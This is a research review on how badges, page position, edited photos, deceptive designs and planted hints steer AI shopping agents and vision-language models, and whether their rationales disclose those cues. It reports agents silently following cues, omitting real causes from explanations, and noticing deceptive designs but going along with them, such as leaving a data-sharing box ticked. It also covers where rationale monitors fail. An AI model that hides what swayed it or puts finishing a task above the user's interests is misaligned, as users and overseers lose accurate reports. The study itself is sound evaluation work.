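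Nine models then chose between pictures of two different items, such as an edited picture of one hotel room and the original picture of another, seeing each pair in both orders. One round of editing made a picture roughly 20 to 40 percentage points more likely to be chosen than the original. With two of the three editing methods, further rounds often added another 10 to 30 points.

The successful product edits tended to add a realistic setting, different lighting or a person using the item, and some showed what was inside. An edited photo might show a kettle steaming on a kitchen counter with its lid open. Seeing inside the kettle could help a buyer, but the steam adds no useful information. Some hotel edits improved the furniture, which would mislead a guest if the real room didn't have it. The researchers acknowledge that some edits may give a model a rational reason to change its choice.

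They also tried using an AI model to even out irrelevant differences between the two pictures before the agent chose. Three passes worked better than one, but the edited pictures kept some of their advantage.

The models in this study had little besides the pictures to go on, and they were not browsing a shop. Results from such a setup can be misleading. The serial-number sentence, for example, won nearly every tie but was worth less than a dollar. A better photograph might also lose to a slightly cheaper rival.

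On web pages, a product's surroundings seem to affect agents' choices more than the sharpness of its photograph. *How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?* (2026) reports that agents clicked more often on items with high-contrast backgrounds, by an average of 11.7 percent across seven colours. They also favoured larger product cards and items near the start of the page. Blurring the product's image had little effect, though blurring the whole card had more. Fonts and text colours had no consistent effect.

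### Badges and early stopping

A badge may also change how many kettles the agent considers. In *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents*, Gebreegziabher, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran four agents on 14 tasks, such as buying shoes and booking a flight, using replicas of well-known sites. Six tasks had badges for discounts, best sellers or popular choices.

When the task included a statement of the user's values, such as frugality or tradition, GPT-4o averaged 2.6 steps on tasks with badges and 5.86 on tasks without them. Agents running Claude and DeepSeek also took significantly fewer steps with badges. The difference for OpenAI's Operator was smaller and could have been due to chance. In the shopping tasks, agents often stopped as soon as they found an item they could justify.

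This fits the early stopping in CAVEAT, but it is weaker evidence than the randomised tests. Badges appeared on only some tasks, so the study compares different purchases. The researchers controlled for the type of task, but some tasks may need fewer steps regardless of badges. Running each task with and without its badges would show whether the badges caused the difference.

### When is it reasonable to follow a cue?

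If the user asks for "a good kettle", an agent has some reason to consider an honest "Overall Pick" badge, because the shop may know which kettles customers return. ACES assigned the badges at random, but the agent had no way to know that. The experiment therefore shows that the badge changed the choice, but not that the agent made a mistake. An agent has an even clearer reason to consider a "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" offer, because a second kettle has value.

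Position usually gives the agent much less information. A shop may list its most relevant products first, but it may also sell the top spots. An agent that can read every product's price and rating has little reason to prefer the top row, especially after the user has told it to ignore position.

To separate the influence of presentation from that of information, a test can change the presentation and keep the information the same. If the choice changes, the agent is responding to the presentation. A test of position can swap the order of two kettles. To test wording, Buecheler and colleagues stated the same fact in two ways. GPT-4o treated "25% of shoppers" and "1 in 4 shoppers" alike, as it should. But it would pay 22.3 percent more for headphones described as kept by nine in ten buyers than for headphones described as returned by one in ten, although the two descriptions mean the same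 thing. Llama 3.3 70B passed this second test.

The reverse test changes the information and keeps the style of the claim. On a coffee machine, "Recommended by coffee experts" was worth 21.6 percent to GPT-4o, while "Recommended by audio experts" was worth 1.9 percent. The endorsement's relevance therefore had some effect on the model's choices. The model may still have given the claim too much weight, since the seller wrote it and the agent couldn't check it.

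A badge is harder to test because removing it also removes whatever information it carries. One could tell the agent that the shop assigned its badges at random and see whether the effect disappears. Another approach is to make one product plainly better. Allouah and colleagues showed agents eight listings that were identical except that one had a rating 0.1 points higher. Gemini 2.5 Flash always chose the higher-rated product, but Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it 29 percent of the time and GPT-4o failed 72 percent of the time. No reasonable preference explains those failures, though some may come from misreading the screenshot.

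People respond to these cues too, but the evidence is mixed on whether agents are only behaving like ordinary shoppers. In the ABxLab tests by Cherep and colleagues, people were much less sensitive than most of the models, and only the added sentence had a statistically reliable effect on their choices. That may be partly because people have their own tastes, while an agent with no instructions has little but ratings, prices and labels to go on. Photographs, however, clearly swayed people. In *Visual Persuasion*, Cherep and colleagues also tested 154 people, who chose original pictures about 30 percent of the time and final edits 62 to 68 percent of the time.

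Even where people do no better, users may reasonably expect an agent to compare all eight kettles with equal care, since that is partly why they delegate the job. An agent's bias also affects everyone who uses the same model, whereas one human shopper may favour the top left of a page and another the middle. When Google updated Gemini 2.5 Flash, one fitness watch's share of purchases in ACES fell by about 25 percentage points, although its listing had not changed.

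## Do models name the visual cues they follow?

Allouah and colleagues needed 500 shuffled pages for each kind of product to show that a product's place on the page changes what agents buy. A user with only one page and one purchase can't run that test. Reading the agent's rationale would be a much easier check if agents reliably named the cues behind their choices.

Researchers have mostly studied this question in the vision-language models that computer-use agents run on, rather than in agents performing tasks. In a typical test, the model is given one still image, answers a multiple-choice question about it and explains its answer.

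### How the planted-cue test works

Researchers ask a model questions about pictures and keep the questions it answers correctly. They ask these again with an added cue that points to a wrong answer, such as a written hint or a mark on the picture, and count how often the model switches to that answer. Then they check whether each of the model's explanations mentions the cue, usually with another language model.

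If the model could already answer a question, a switch is probably due to the cue, but it can still happen by chance. *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models* (Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues, 2026) therefore drew ten responses to each question with the cue and ten without it, and subtracted one rate from the other, which is the same calculation as the steering effect.

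Miles Turpin and three colleagues first ran the test on text in their 2023 paper *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues summarise it as showing that cues such as a suggested answer could change a model's answer without appearing in its reasoning.

Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What They Say*, sort the responses into four outcomes:

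| | Rationale mentions the cue | Rationale omits the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Model picks the endorsed wrong answer | Acknowledged following | Silent following |
| Model picks another answer | Acknowledged resistance | Unacknowledged resistance |

Resisting a cue isn't the same as being right, since the model may pick a different wrong answer. A rationale that rejects the cue still acknowledges it. The rate of silent following is

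$$P(\text{silent following}) = P(\text{follow}) \times \big(1 - P(\text{acknowledge} \mid \text{follow})\big)$$

The rate can therefore fall because the model follows the cue less often, or because it follows the cue just as often but mentions it more. The rate can also be low when the model never mentions the cue. If a model follows a cue in 2 of 100 pictures and mentions it in neither case, its rate of silent following is only 2 percent.

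### The cues that rationales leave out

Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, ran this kind of test on 12 vision-language models. They used 100 questions about photographs in which coloured boxes marked two objects, and the model had to decide which object was closer to the camera. Each of their three text cues had a rough counterpart in the picture:

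| Cue in the text | Cue in the picture |
|---|---|
| A hint naming one of the answers | A hint written on the picture |
| Asterisks around one answer | A thicker box around one object |
| The order of the two answers | Which object is on the left |

Each question had two versions, one where the cue favoured the right answer and one where it favoured the wrong one. The researchers examined the cases where the model's answer changed with the cue. GPT-4.1 sorted the rationales by whether they relied on the cue, mentioned it but discarded it, or never mentioned it.

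Their scheme counts only the first group as faithful. If a rationale dismisses a hint but the answer changed with the hint, the rationale acknowledges the cue but misreports its influence. Studies that count every mention as acknowledgement will give such a rationale a higher score.

QVQ, OpenAI's o4-mini and two Gemini 2.5 models had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers. They named the cues far more often than the other models, which almost never did, however much a cue affected their accuracy. But even the reasoning models mentioned cues in the picture less often than cues in the text, and they hardly ever mentioned the thickness of a box or which object was on the left. Balasubramanian and colleagues could read only a summary of o4-mini's reasoning and whatever reasoning the Gemini models wrote in their replies, so they may have missed some mentions.

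They suspect that models leave out cues that would sound unreasonable as reasons, such as the thickness of a box, more than plausible ones, such as a hint. Results on two existing sets of pictures fit this idea. In the first, models had to tell water birds from land birds in pictures of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and the background often indicated the answer. Qwen2.5-VL-72B was right 98 percent of the time when the background matched the bird and 75 percent when it didn't, and 88 percent of the rationales examined cited the background. In the second, models had to decide whether a celebrity's hair was blond. The same model was right 92 percent of the time on typical photographs and 82 percent on photographs of blond men and of women with other hair colours. None of its rationales gave gender as a reason, and no model gave it in more than 1 percent of rationales, though many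 rationales mentioned gender in passing.

The hair result is less certain than it looks because no two photographs differed only in the person's gender. We therefore can't tell which of the model's errors gender caused, and some of the rationales that didn't mention gender may have left out nothing that affected the model's answer.

Models in these tests rarely mention position or size, although both affected shopping agents' choices. On this evidence, an agent that favours the top row would probably explain its purchase without mentioning the row. It would be more likely to mention an "Overall Pick" badge, which sounds like a reason to buy.

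In some rationales, the model reasoned towards the right answer and then abruptly chose the other one, inadvertently revealing the cue's influence. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that a monitoring program could look for such reversals. But these reversals were less common with picture cues, which the models also seldom mentioned.

### What a reader has to know in advance

Checking a rationale for a known hint is easier than checking it without knowing what to look for. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues measured the difference on mathematics problems where the picture contained the whole problem and the only text was a misleading hint. One version of their monitor, another language model, was told there might be a hint and judged whether it had influenced the reasoning. A second version judged only whether the model being checked had relied mainly on the picture or on text.

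With reasoning-trained models, the informed monitor often succeeded because the rationales mentioned the hint. The uninformed monitor did worse because a long, fluent rationale that worked the hint into its argument looked like genuine reading of the diagram. With ordinary models, the uninformed monitor did better than the informed one. These models' shorter rationales seldom mentioned the hint but contradicted the picture, which the uninformed monitor could detect. Using GPT-5.4-mini as the monitor in two of these comparisons gave similar scores, so a weak monitor doesn't seem to explain the results.

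For most hints, writing them inside the picture barely changed how often models followed them or how well the monitor detected them. This seems at odds with the earlier study's finding that rationales mention written hints less often when they are in the picture. However, the two studies used different models, and a monitor can infer a hint's influence from a contradiction even when the rationale never mentions the hint. Only the earlier study tested wordless cues such as position, which the rationales almost never mentioned.

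Measured acknowledgment rates also depend on the scoring method. In *Lie to Me* (2026), 12 reasoning models acknowledged the hints they had followed between 39.7 and 89.9 percent of the time, with Claude Sonnet as the judge. A different scoring method raised the average from 69.7 to 82.6 percent and reversed the order of two models. OLMo-3.1-32B-Think scored 81.0 percent with Sonnet and 71.9 percent with the other method, while the smaller OLMo-3-7B-Think scored 56.9 and 80.2 percent. Small differences in this kind of test are therefore weak evidence that one model acknowledges hints more often than another.

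### More acknowledgement and more errors

Rahimiakbar and colleagues tested whether models that notice and mention a misleading cue are better at resisting it. In one task, the model has to name the colour of one polygon in a picture of several. Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly called an eight-sided polygon purple, but answered "red" when marks on the picture indicated that answer. Its rationale for "red" described the polygon and didn't mention the marks.

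The model was tested on 50 scenes that it had answered correctly without cues. Each scene was shown once with only marks on the picture indicating the wrong answer, and once with a line of text indicating it too.

| Outcome | Misleading marks only | Misleading marks and text |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged following | 4 | 43 |
| Silent following | 40 | 6 |
| Acknowledged resistance | 3 | 0 |
| Unacknowledged resistance | 3 | 1 |

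Adding the text raised the error rate from 88 to 98 percent and cut silent following from 80 to 12 percent. The model made slightly more errors but disclosed their cause more often in its rationales, so judging it by silent following alone would wrongly suggest a large improvement.

Most of the rationales named only part of the cause, though. Of the 49 rationales for the errors, 35 mentioned only the text, three mentioned only the marks, five mentioned both and six mentioned neither. So 41 left out the marks, even though the marks alone had misled the model in 44 scenes. A developer who read these rationales and removed only the text would still have had a model that was wrong most of the time.

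The table below gives results for all four open models on the polygons and on photographs with recoloured objects. I converted the published counts into percentages of scenes.

| Pictures | Model | Scenes | Marks only: followed | Marks only: silently | Marks and text: followed | Marks and text: silently |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polygons | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50 | 88 | 80 | 98 | 12 |
| Polygons | Qwen3.5-9B | 48 | 17 | 4 | 50 | 0 |
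| Polygons | InternVL3.5-8B | 33 | 94 | 12 | 100 | 0 |
| Polygons | Gemma3-4B | 18 | 83 | 39 | 89 | 61 |
| Photographs | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68 | 28 | 28 | 84 | 72–74 |
| Photographs | Qwen3.5-9B | 45 | 0 | 0 | 18 | 4 |
| Photographs | InternVL3.5-8B | 41 | 29 | 29 | 66 | 34 |
| Photographs | Gemma3-4B | 26 | 31 | 27 | 92 | 88 |

Adding the text increased errors in every row. Acknowledgement became more common in three of the four polygon rows and less common in all four photograph rows. The main example therefore shows that more acknowledgement does not always mean more resistance, but the results do not support a general rule that resistance falls as acknowledgement rises.

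Small commercial models varied just as much. On questions about art style and visual similarity, GPT-6 Luna followed the cues in 19 of 22 cases and never mentioned them. On the polygons, it followed them in 12 of 34 cases and mentioned them in half of those. On the photographs, it never followed them. Claude Haiku 5.5 followed the cues in only 2 of 49 photographs, and in 38 it mentioned them but resisted them. A model can mention a cue whether it follows or resists it, so a mention doesn't show that the model is safe from the cue.

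### Asking the model to disclose

A developer might instruct the model to list its evidence and mention any cues before answering. On 40 polygon scenes that allowed a fair comparison, this instruction cut Qwen2.5's silent errors from six to zero, but its total number of errors stayed at 39.

On 65 photographs, the error rate rose from 83 to 95 percent with the instruction, and the rationales mentioned the cues less often, although the instruction was to mention them. Across 12 combinations of model and task, errors rose in seven, fell in three and stayed the same in two.

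Warning the model that a suggestion might be wrong produced a result similar to the polygon one. Rahimiakbar and colleagues attributed a text hint to an earlier annotator who might have made a mistake. Qwen2.5 followed the hint in 43 of 49 scenes, both with this warning and in the comparison condition, but the number of scenes in which it followed the hint without mentioning it was 5 with the warning and 39 in the comparison condition.

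The study has weaknesses, most of which the researchers acknowledge. They chose the 50-scene comparison after the fact, and the rise in errors from 44 to 49 is not statistically significant after correction for all 24 comparisons in that part of the study. The fall in silence is far too large for that to matter. Adding text also strengthened and repeated the cue and gave the model something easier to put into words, so the comparison can't show that acknowledgement itself causes or prevents anything. The four open models have only 4 to 9 billion parameters, and the researchers don't claim the results hold for larger models or for those with extended reasoning. The judge was accurate, though, matching two human checkers' final labels in 112 of 113 judgements on a sample of 100 responses.

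### Did the model see the cue?

When a rationale omits a visual cue that changed the answer, the model may never have registered the cue as an endorsement, or it may have registered it and left it out. The first problem calls for better vision and the second for more honest reporting, but the planted-cue test gives the same result for both.

*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) asks the model, after it has answered, whether it noticed a hint and whether the hint influenced it. The paper treats a yes as proof that the model saw the hint and deliberately withheld it. A yes doesn't prove this, because the hint is still in the conversation and the model can find it when asked. A leading question also encourages the model to agree, and the answer comes from the same model whose explanations are in doubt.

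*SPD-Faith Bench* (Lv, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 3,000 pairs of almost identical photographs. In each pair, one or more objects change colour, move or disappear. The model has to find and explain the differences, which it can't do from general knowledge. Among 12 models, GLM-4.5V was best at noticing that something had changed, succeeding 92.5 percent of the time, but its reasoning scored only 58.3 percent for agreement with what had changed.

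Lv and colleagues describe two kinds of failure. In "perceptual blindness", the model pays little attention to the region that changed and guesses. In "perception-reasoning dissociation", it attends to the right region but describes it wrongly. They also asked each model, in separate questions, whether two pictures were the same and whether they were different. GPT-4o contradicted itself on 5 percent of easy pairs and 22.8 percent of hard ones, which fits the idea that models guess when they can't see clearly. But seven of the nine open models contradicted themselves less on the hard pairs, which may be because a model that misses the change altogether can consistently answer "same".

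Their reasoning score measures whether the rationale matches the picture, not whether it gives the model's actual reason for its choice. If a model misreads a kettle's price as $24 and buys the kettle for that reason, a rationale citing the $24 price misdescribes the page but correctly explains the purchase. A rationale can also describe the picture accurately and have nothing to do with the choice.

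### Did the cue it named cause the answer?

A model's mention of a visual cue doesn't prove that the cue influenced its choice. For example, the model may list a badge among a kettle's features but choose the kettle for its price. Testing whether the badge mattered requires changing it in the screenshot and checking whether the model's choice changes.

Menzat, Süss and colleagues do this in *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026). They don't plant a cue but use image-editing software to remove an object that was already there, such as a backpack. Then they measure how far the model's probabilities for the possible answers move:

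$$\text{shift} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k \left| p_k - p'_k \right|$$

Here *p*ₖ is the probability of answer *k* with the original picture and *p′*ₖ is its probability with the edited one. The shift is 0 if the probabilities stay the same and 1 if all the probability moves to other answers. If rationales accurately reflected what influenced the answer, they would include the objects whose removal causes large shifts and leave out the rest, so the size of the shift would correlate strongly with whether the object is mentioned.

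An object's effect on the answer correlated only weakly with its mention in the model's stated reasoning. Across eight open models, the correlation on the two sets of questions averaged 0.20 and 0.13 for rationales written before the answer, and 0.30 and 0.26 for explanations written after it. Rationales sometimes omitted an object that had a large effect on the answer and mentioned one that had little.

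A simpler version of the test counts a failure only when removing the object changes the model's top answer and the explanation never mentions the object. All the models scored between 86 and 96 percent, mostly because removing one object seldom changed the top answer.

Explanations written after the answer may do better partly because the model already has its answer and can pick out the objects that support it. Noise may also have weakened the correlation in the reasoning-first condition. When the software redrew pictures without removing anything, Qwen3.5-9B's probabilities still moved by an average of 0.035 if it answered first and 0.079 if it reasoned first, compared with 0.096 and 0.138 when an object was removed. More than half of the average reasoning-first shift therefore occurred without any missing object. Computer-use agents usually write their rationale before they act, so the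 weaker reasoning-first results are more relevant to them.

### Did the rationale play any part?

The planted-cue test treats a rationale as a report of what influenced the answer, but the model may also use the rationale to reach the answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that researchers have been too quick to call a rationale unfaithful because it omits a hint. Any short account of a huge computation leaves things out, but what it includes can still be accurate.

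Working with text-only models, they separated two routes from a hint to an answer. Let *x* be the question, *x*ₕ the question with the hint, *c* the rationale the model writes without the hint, and *c*ₕ the one it writes with it. If *p* is the probability of the hinted answer, then

$$\text{direct effect} = \mathbb{E}\big[p(x_h, c) - p(x, c)\big]$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = \mathbb{E}\big[p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)\big]$$

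The direct effect is how much the answer changes when the hint is added and the old rationale is kept. The indirect effect is how much it changes when the hint is left out and the old rationale is replaced with the one the hint produced. With a hint attributed to a Stanford professor, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models tested. The rationales never mentioned the hint, but it had changed them enough to change the answers.

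In the kettle case, a badge might lead the agent to write about the badged kettle's fast boil and large capacity, and those reasons might then lead it to buy the kettle. The stated reasons would be part of the real cause, which would somewhat reassure a researcher trying to understand the model. It would reassure a user much less, because the user would read two sensible reasons and never learn about the badge.

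How much the reasoning in a rationale matters is less clear. Rahimiakbar and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 on 50 photographs with misleading cues, varying the text they supplied as the beginning of its response. With nothing supplied, the model got none right. It got 30 right when given the rationale it had written for the same photograph without the cues, 38 when given only the answer from that rationale, and one when given the reasoning with the answer removed. The supplied answer therefore accounted for most of the improvement. Part of the indirect effect that Zaman and Srivastava measured may also come from the stated answer, since a rationale written under a hint often includes the hinted answer.

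Other results suggest that models rely heavily on the text they have already written. *Seeing Is Not Checking* (2026) inserted false statements about a picture, such as the wrong colour for a cap, into models' reasoning. The models could still see the picture, but they recovered much better when given the same evidence as text. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues followed 18 models step by step and found that the final answer was often already the most probable one before the reasoning began or within its first few steps. Much of the later reasoning strengthened an early choice, though reasoning-trained models corrected themselves more often on mathematics problems.

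Zaman and Srivastava also drew many rationales for the same question. For Gemma 3 4B, the chance that at least one of 16 rationales named the professor's hint was nearly 90 percent. They take this as evidence that a single rationale is often merely incomplete. But a model that names the hint in only 13 percent of its rationales would name it at least once in 16 tries about 89 percent of the time, and an agent writes only one rationale for an action such as buying a kettle. In the small models, drawing more rationales helped very little with subtler hints, such as marks beside the answer.

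Counts of how many rationales name the hint can be unreliable. The study's judge agreed with human labels 80 percent of the time, but only 36 percent of the rationales it marked as naming the hint did so, and it found only 31 percent of all the rationales that named it. Two of the study's analyses reached the same conclusions when repeated on rationales that contained none of the hint's words.

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that rationales are neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a model. The two papers give similar practical advice, although their positions look opposed. Both recommend other tests alongside the rationale, and neither recommends that developers stop reading rationales.

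### What the model's internals add

If the rationale omits a cue, traces of it may still exist inside the model. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) trained small classifiers, called probes, on the internal activity of text models to identify which answer a hint had pointed to. The probes used the model's state at the end of a rationale that never mentioned the hint. In one model, the hinted answer was easier to identify early in the rationale and near its end than in the middle. The paper suggests that the model returns to the hinted answer as it prepares to respond.

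A successful probe shows that the information is present, not that the model uses it. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026), which studies models that look for hazards on building sites, makes this point about its own probes and separately tests whether the models use the information by intervening on them. Probes at the end of a rationale are also harder to interpret, because the model has often settled on an answer by then. If it followed the hint, a probe that finds the hinted answer may only be detecting the model's own choice.

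Rahimiakbar and colleagues met the same limit with a different method. They copied a model's internal state from just before its final answer into a separate, text-only prompt, without the rationale. When the original picture had contained misleading marks, the model answering the new prompt gave more probability to the wrong answer they supported, by 38.5 percentage points for Qwen2.5. The probability rose both in the 13 scenes where the model had followed the marks without mentioning them (from 20.7 to 46.5 percent) and in the four where it had acknowledged them (from 9 to 73.5 percent). The state carried the wrong answer in both cases, but this doesn't show that the model had recognised the marks, and the researchers don't claim that it does.

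It is easy to read too much into attention maps, which show how much weight a model gives each part of a picture. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) found almost no relationship between how concentrated a model's attention was and whether it answered correctly, with a correlation of 0.001 over 3,090 examples. Attention still mattered, since hiding the 30 percent of the picture that received the most attention lowered accuracy by 8 to 11 points. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) reports that models often attend to the right evidence and still answer wrongly. Heavy attention to a badge would therefore be a reason to rerun the page without it, and the rerun would provide the evidence of whether the model followed the badge.

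Internal methods also need the model's weights, which are private for most commercial agents.

### From set questions to agents

All of these experiments use still images or text, and nearly all use tasks with fixed answers. The results would apply to an agent buying a kettle only if several assumptions held.

The task needs a baseline against which to detect a cue's influence. The polygon task has one right answer, so a model's switch to the endorsed colour is a clear sign that it followed the endorsement. When an agent chooses between two kettles, both may be reasonable purchases, so a badge's influence would be visible only as an average effect over many runs. That average can't show whether any particular rationale left out a real cause.

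A monitor also has to know which cues to look for. A test picture contains one or two planted cues, while a shop page has badges, prices, photographs, positions and advertisements, any of which could have swayed the agent's choice. A rationale can't list them all, and a monitor reading it would be like the uninformed monitor in the mathematics test. An agent may also take in cues through its tools, which a single-picture test leaves out.

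Agents' rationales would also have to resemble the step-by-step explanations in these tests. Some agents write a single sentence before a click, which leaves less room to acknowledge a cue. Others run on much larger models with long training in reasoning, which name cues more often. An agent also takes many steps. A badge might determine which product page it opens at the third step, and by the tenth its rationale could be an accurate comparison of the only two kettles it looked at, with no mention of the badge.

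Models mentioned cues that sound like reasons more often than cues that don't. This seems the finding most likely to carry over to shopping agents, because it appeared with several kinds of cue and in three different sets of pictures. If it does, the agents' rationales will mention a product's badge much more often than its row. Researchers could test this by running a shop like ACES, with positions and badges assigned at random, and reading the rationale for every purchase.

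## Do agents at work reveal that a page has steered them?

An agent buying a kettle may look at a dozen screenshots and write a rationale for every click. Any of these rationales could mention the pop-up the agent obeyed or the badge that decided its choice. A developer can search them for signs of steering, but the user normally reads only the final report, which may leave out what the agent wrote earlier.

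### Noticing a deceptive design and using it anyway

Tang and colleagues read agents' rationales in their study of 16 deceptive designs. They built a mock website for each design, styled after sites such as Amazon, Instagram and YouTube, and gave the agents an ordinary task, such as buying a product or subscribing to a creator. Four of the six agents ran a general model (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 or Gemini 2.0 Flash) in the Browser Use framework. The other two were commercial computer-use agents, OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's Claude.

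The researchers scored awareness separately from avoidance. They counted an agent as aware of a design if its rationale explicitly recognised the design or described the element as deceptive or manipulative. No agent was aware of more than six of the 16 designs, and most recognised only three or four. Yet all six agents avoided the designs that relied on visual emphasis, emotional pressure, scarcity, urgency, shaming or social proof.

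Much of that avoidance looks accidental. GPT-4o passed the test on a page that used emotional language to promote a product, but its rationale was only that it was taking the first reasonably priced item. If the page had listed the promoted product first, the agent would probably have bought it for the same reason. So when a rationale doesn't mention a cue, we can't tell from the rationale alone whether the cue influenced the agent.

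Agents that noticed a steering element on a page often went along with it. Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3 mentioned a pre-ticked box that shared the user's information but left it ticked. One reasoned that it had nothing to do because the box was already ticked. Claude 3.7 also saw a duplicate item in its shopping cart and still went to checkout. Tang and colleagues conclude that agents put finishing the task ahead of protecting the user, especially when protection takes an extra step.

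A simpler possible explanation for the remark about the ticked box is that the agent took the tick for the form's normal state and suspected nothing. GPT-4o made a similar mistake when it subscribed to a creator. A confusingly worded box led it to believe that the subscription required consent to personalised advertising, so it consented. Rationales like these mention the cue, but a monitor looking for signs of suspicion would find none. A monitor that flagged every mention of a tick box would raise false alarms on most honest forms.

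In Cuvin and colleagues' examples, the agents state their suspicion explicitly. The researchers had given some agents definitions of deceptive designs and warnings about them. A few of these agents recognised a design as deceptive, then justified using it anyway. Another encountered terms and conditions with a button for skipping them. It joked that nobody reads such things and clicked the button as the most efficient way forward. A developer who read these rationales would at least learn why the agent clicked, but the examples were selected, so they don't show how often this happens.

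Recognising the manipulation seems to help agents more against planted instructions than against deceptive designs, though no experiment has compared the two directly on the same agents. In Liao and colleagues' reruns, Claude Opus 4.6 carried on with the user's request whenever it recognised the planted text as an attack. The difference may arise because an agent can ignore a planted command without extra work, but has to untick a box or remove an item from the cart to resist a deceptive design.

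Operator's reasons are the weakest part of Tang and colleagues' evidence. Operator doesn't normally show its rationale, so they asked it after the task to give its reasons for every decision. By then the agent had seen the later pages and knew how the task had turned out, so it could explain an early click with a reason it had found only afterwards. Asking for a reason for every decision also encourages the agent to supply one even where it had none. If its list leaves out the ticked box, the agent may have missed the box, or may have noticed it and not thought it worth listing. The Browser Use agents' reasons are better evidence of what they were considering at the time, because the agents wrote them with each action, before the software carried it out.

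On four of the designs, both commercial agents stopped and asked the user what to do. Tang and colleagues attribute this to a general policy of confirming sensitive actions, such as accepting terms of service. Pausing lets the user see the choice before the agent makes it, but the agent may not have recognised that the design was deceptive.

### The same words in a message and in a tool's output

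Agents encounter most cues in material they fetch while working, such as web pages, files and emails, but the usual planted-cue test puts the cue in the user's message. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this difference matters. Its test set, FACE-Eval, has 5,000 cases with a cue and 100 without.

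In each case, the model answers a question that people disagree about, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The cue is evidence of the user's views, either a short summary that states them or material from which the model has to infer them, such as emails, Slack messages or browsing history. The researchers put the same text in the user's message in some cases and in a tool's output in others. For the tool cases, they wrote the request to the tool themselves and let the model continue from the result.

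They use three measures. The cue-following rate (CFR) is the share of answers that take the user's side. The verbalised commitment rate (VCR) is the share of those answers whose rationale states a decision to tailor the answer to the user. The unverbalised adoption rate (UAR) is the share of all cued cases in which the answer takes the user's side and the rationale doesn't record that decision:

$$\text{UAR} = \text{CFR} \times (1 - \text{VCR})$$

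If a model takes the user's side in 50 of 100 cases and records the decision in 30 of them, its VCR is 60 percent and its UAR is 20 percent. The formula has the same form as the one for silent following, but the test is stricter. A rationale that mentions the user's politics once and then argues for the user's side throughout would pass most planted-cue tests, because it names the cue. It would fail this test unless it also stated that the model is fitting its answer to the user. UAR therefore tends to be higher than the rate of silent following.

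Gema and colleagues tested 15 open models with between 4 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters, and all of them recorded the decision less often when the cue came through a tool. The difference in VCR ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. UAR was higher for cues in tool output on every model, by 3 to 21 points. The models didn't follow those cues more often. Across all models, the cue-following rate was highest for a summary in the user's message, at 58 percent, and lowest for raw material from a tool, at 43 percent.

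Every model also disclosed less when given raw material than when given a summary. When the researchers gave 11 of the models the cue by itself and asked which side it favoured, each was right more than 80 percent of the time, so the gap probably wasn't due to models failing to work out the preference. The gap also remained when the researchers compared summaries and raw material that the models had rated as about equally clear.

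It is unclear why a tool's output goes unrecorded more often. Gema and colleagues suggest that training may have taught models to handle tool output differently from a user's words, or to report the two differently. They also suggest that the model judging the rationales may have recognised one style of reporting better than the other. A second judge found the same pattern but gave every model a higher VCR, so the direction of the result is more certain than the exact figures.

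Some of the apparent following may also be coincidence. Each preference has only two sides, so a model that ignores the cue can still end up on the user's side, and it then has no decision to follow the cue to mention in its rationale. If models ignore tool output more often than they ignore users, more of the apparent following in the tool cases would be coincidence, and VCR would fall even if the models mentioned every cue they did follow. The researchers reduced this problem by keeping only the cases in which the same model had taken no firm position without the cue, but they couldn't remove it entirely.

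Instructions didn't reliably close the gap in UAR between tool output and user messages. When models were told to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source and explain how it had shaped the answer, the gap narrowed on seven models and widened on four. For three Qwen models and GPT-OSS-20B, it narrowed mainly because they mentioned cues in the user's message less often, so the change wasn't really an improvement. Telling the models that a monitoring system would review their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points. More reasoning helped some models. Raising GPT-OSS-120B's effort from medium to high lowered UAR by 5 to 12 points, but DeepSeek V4 Pro showed no clear change.

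### How much does the rationale tell a monitor?

Gema and colleagues also had another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, read transcripts and score how far each answer had been tailored to the user. They measured how often it scored a random transcript with tailoring above a random one without, which would be 0.5 for guessing. When GPT-5.6-Luna could read both the answer and the rationale, it reached 0.71 to 0.73.

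Most of this came from the answer. The rationale added only 0.01 to 0.02 for cues in the user's message, and any gain for cues in a tool's output was indistinguishable from chance. A weaker monitor, GPT-4o-mini, gained 0.02 to 0.03 from the rationale wherever the cue appeared. Both monitors received transcripts that included the cue, so they could compare it with the answer. A monitor watching a shopping agent could similarly compare the purchase with the page, and on this evidence that comparison would probably be more informative than the agent's explanation.

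FACE-Eval uses no screenshots, so applying its results to computer-use agents is an inference, though one with some basis. In Anthropic's loop, the developer's program returns each screenshot as the result of an action the model requested, so a badge on the screen reaches the model much as FACE-Eval's tool output does. The badge is also more like FACE-Eval's raw material, because it comes without a summary of how it might affect the choice. In FACE-Eval, disclosure was lower for both tool output and raw material.

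But a badge reflects what the shop wants, while FACE-Eval's cues reflect what the user believes, which a model often has good reason to take into account. A model that writes for an expert because the user's notes show expertise is being helpful. Models may also describe pictures differently from text. And each FACE-Eval case is a single reply, so it provides little evidence about an agent that sees a cue on one page and acts on it five pages later.

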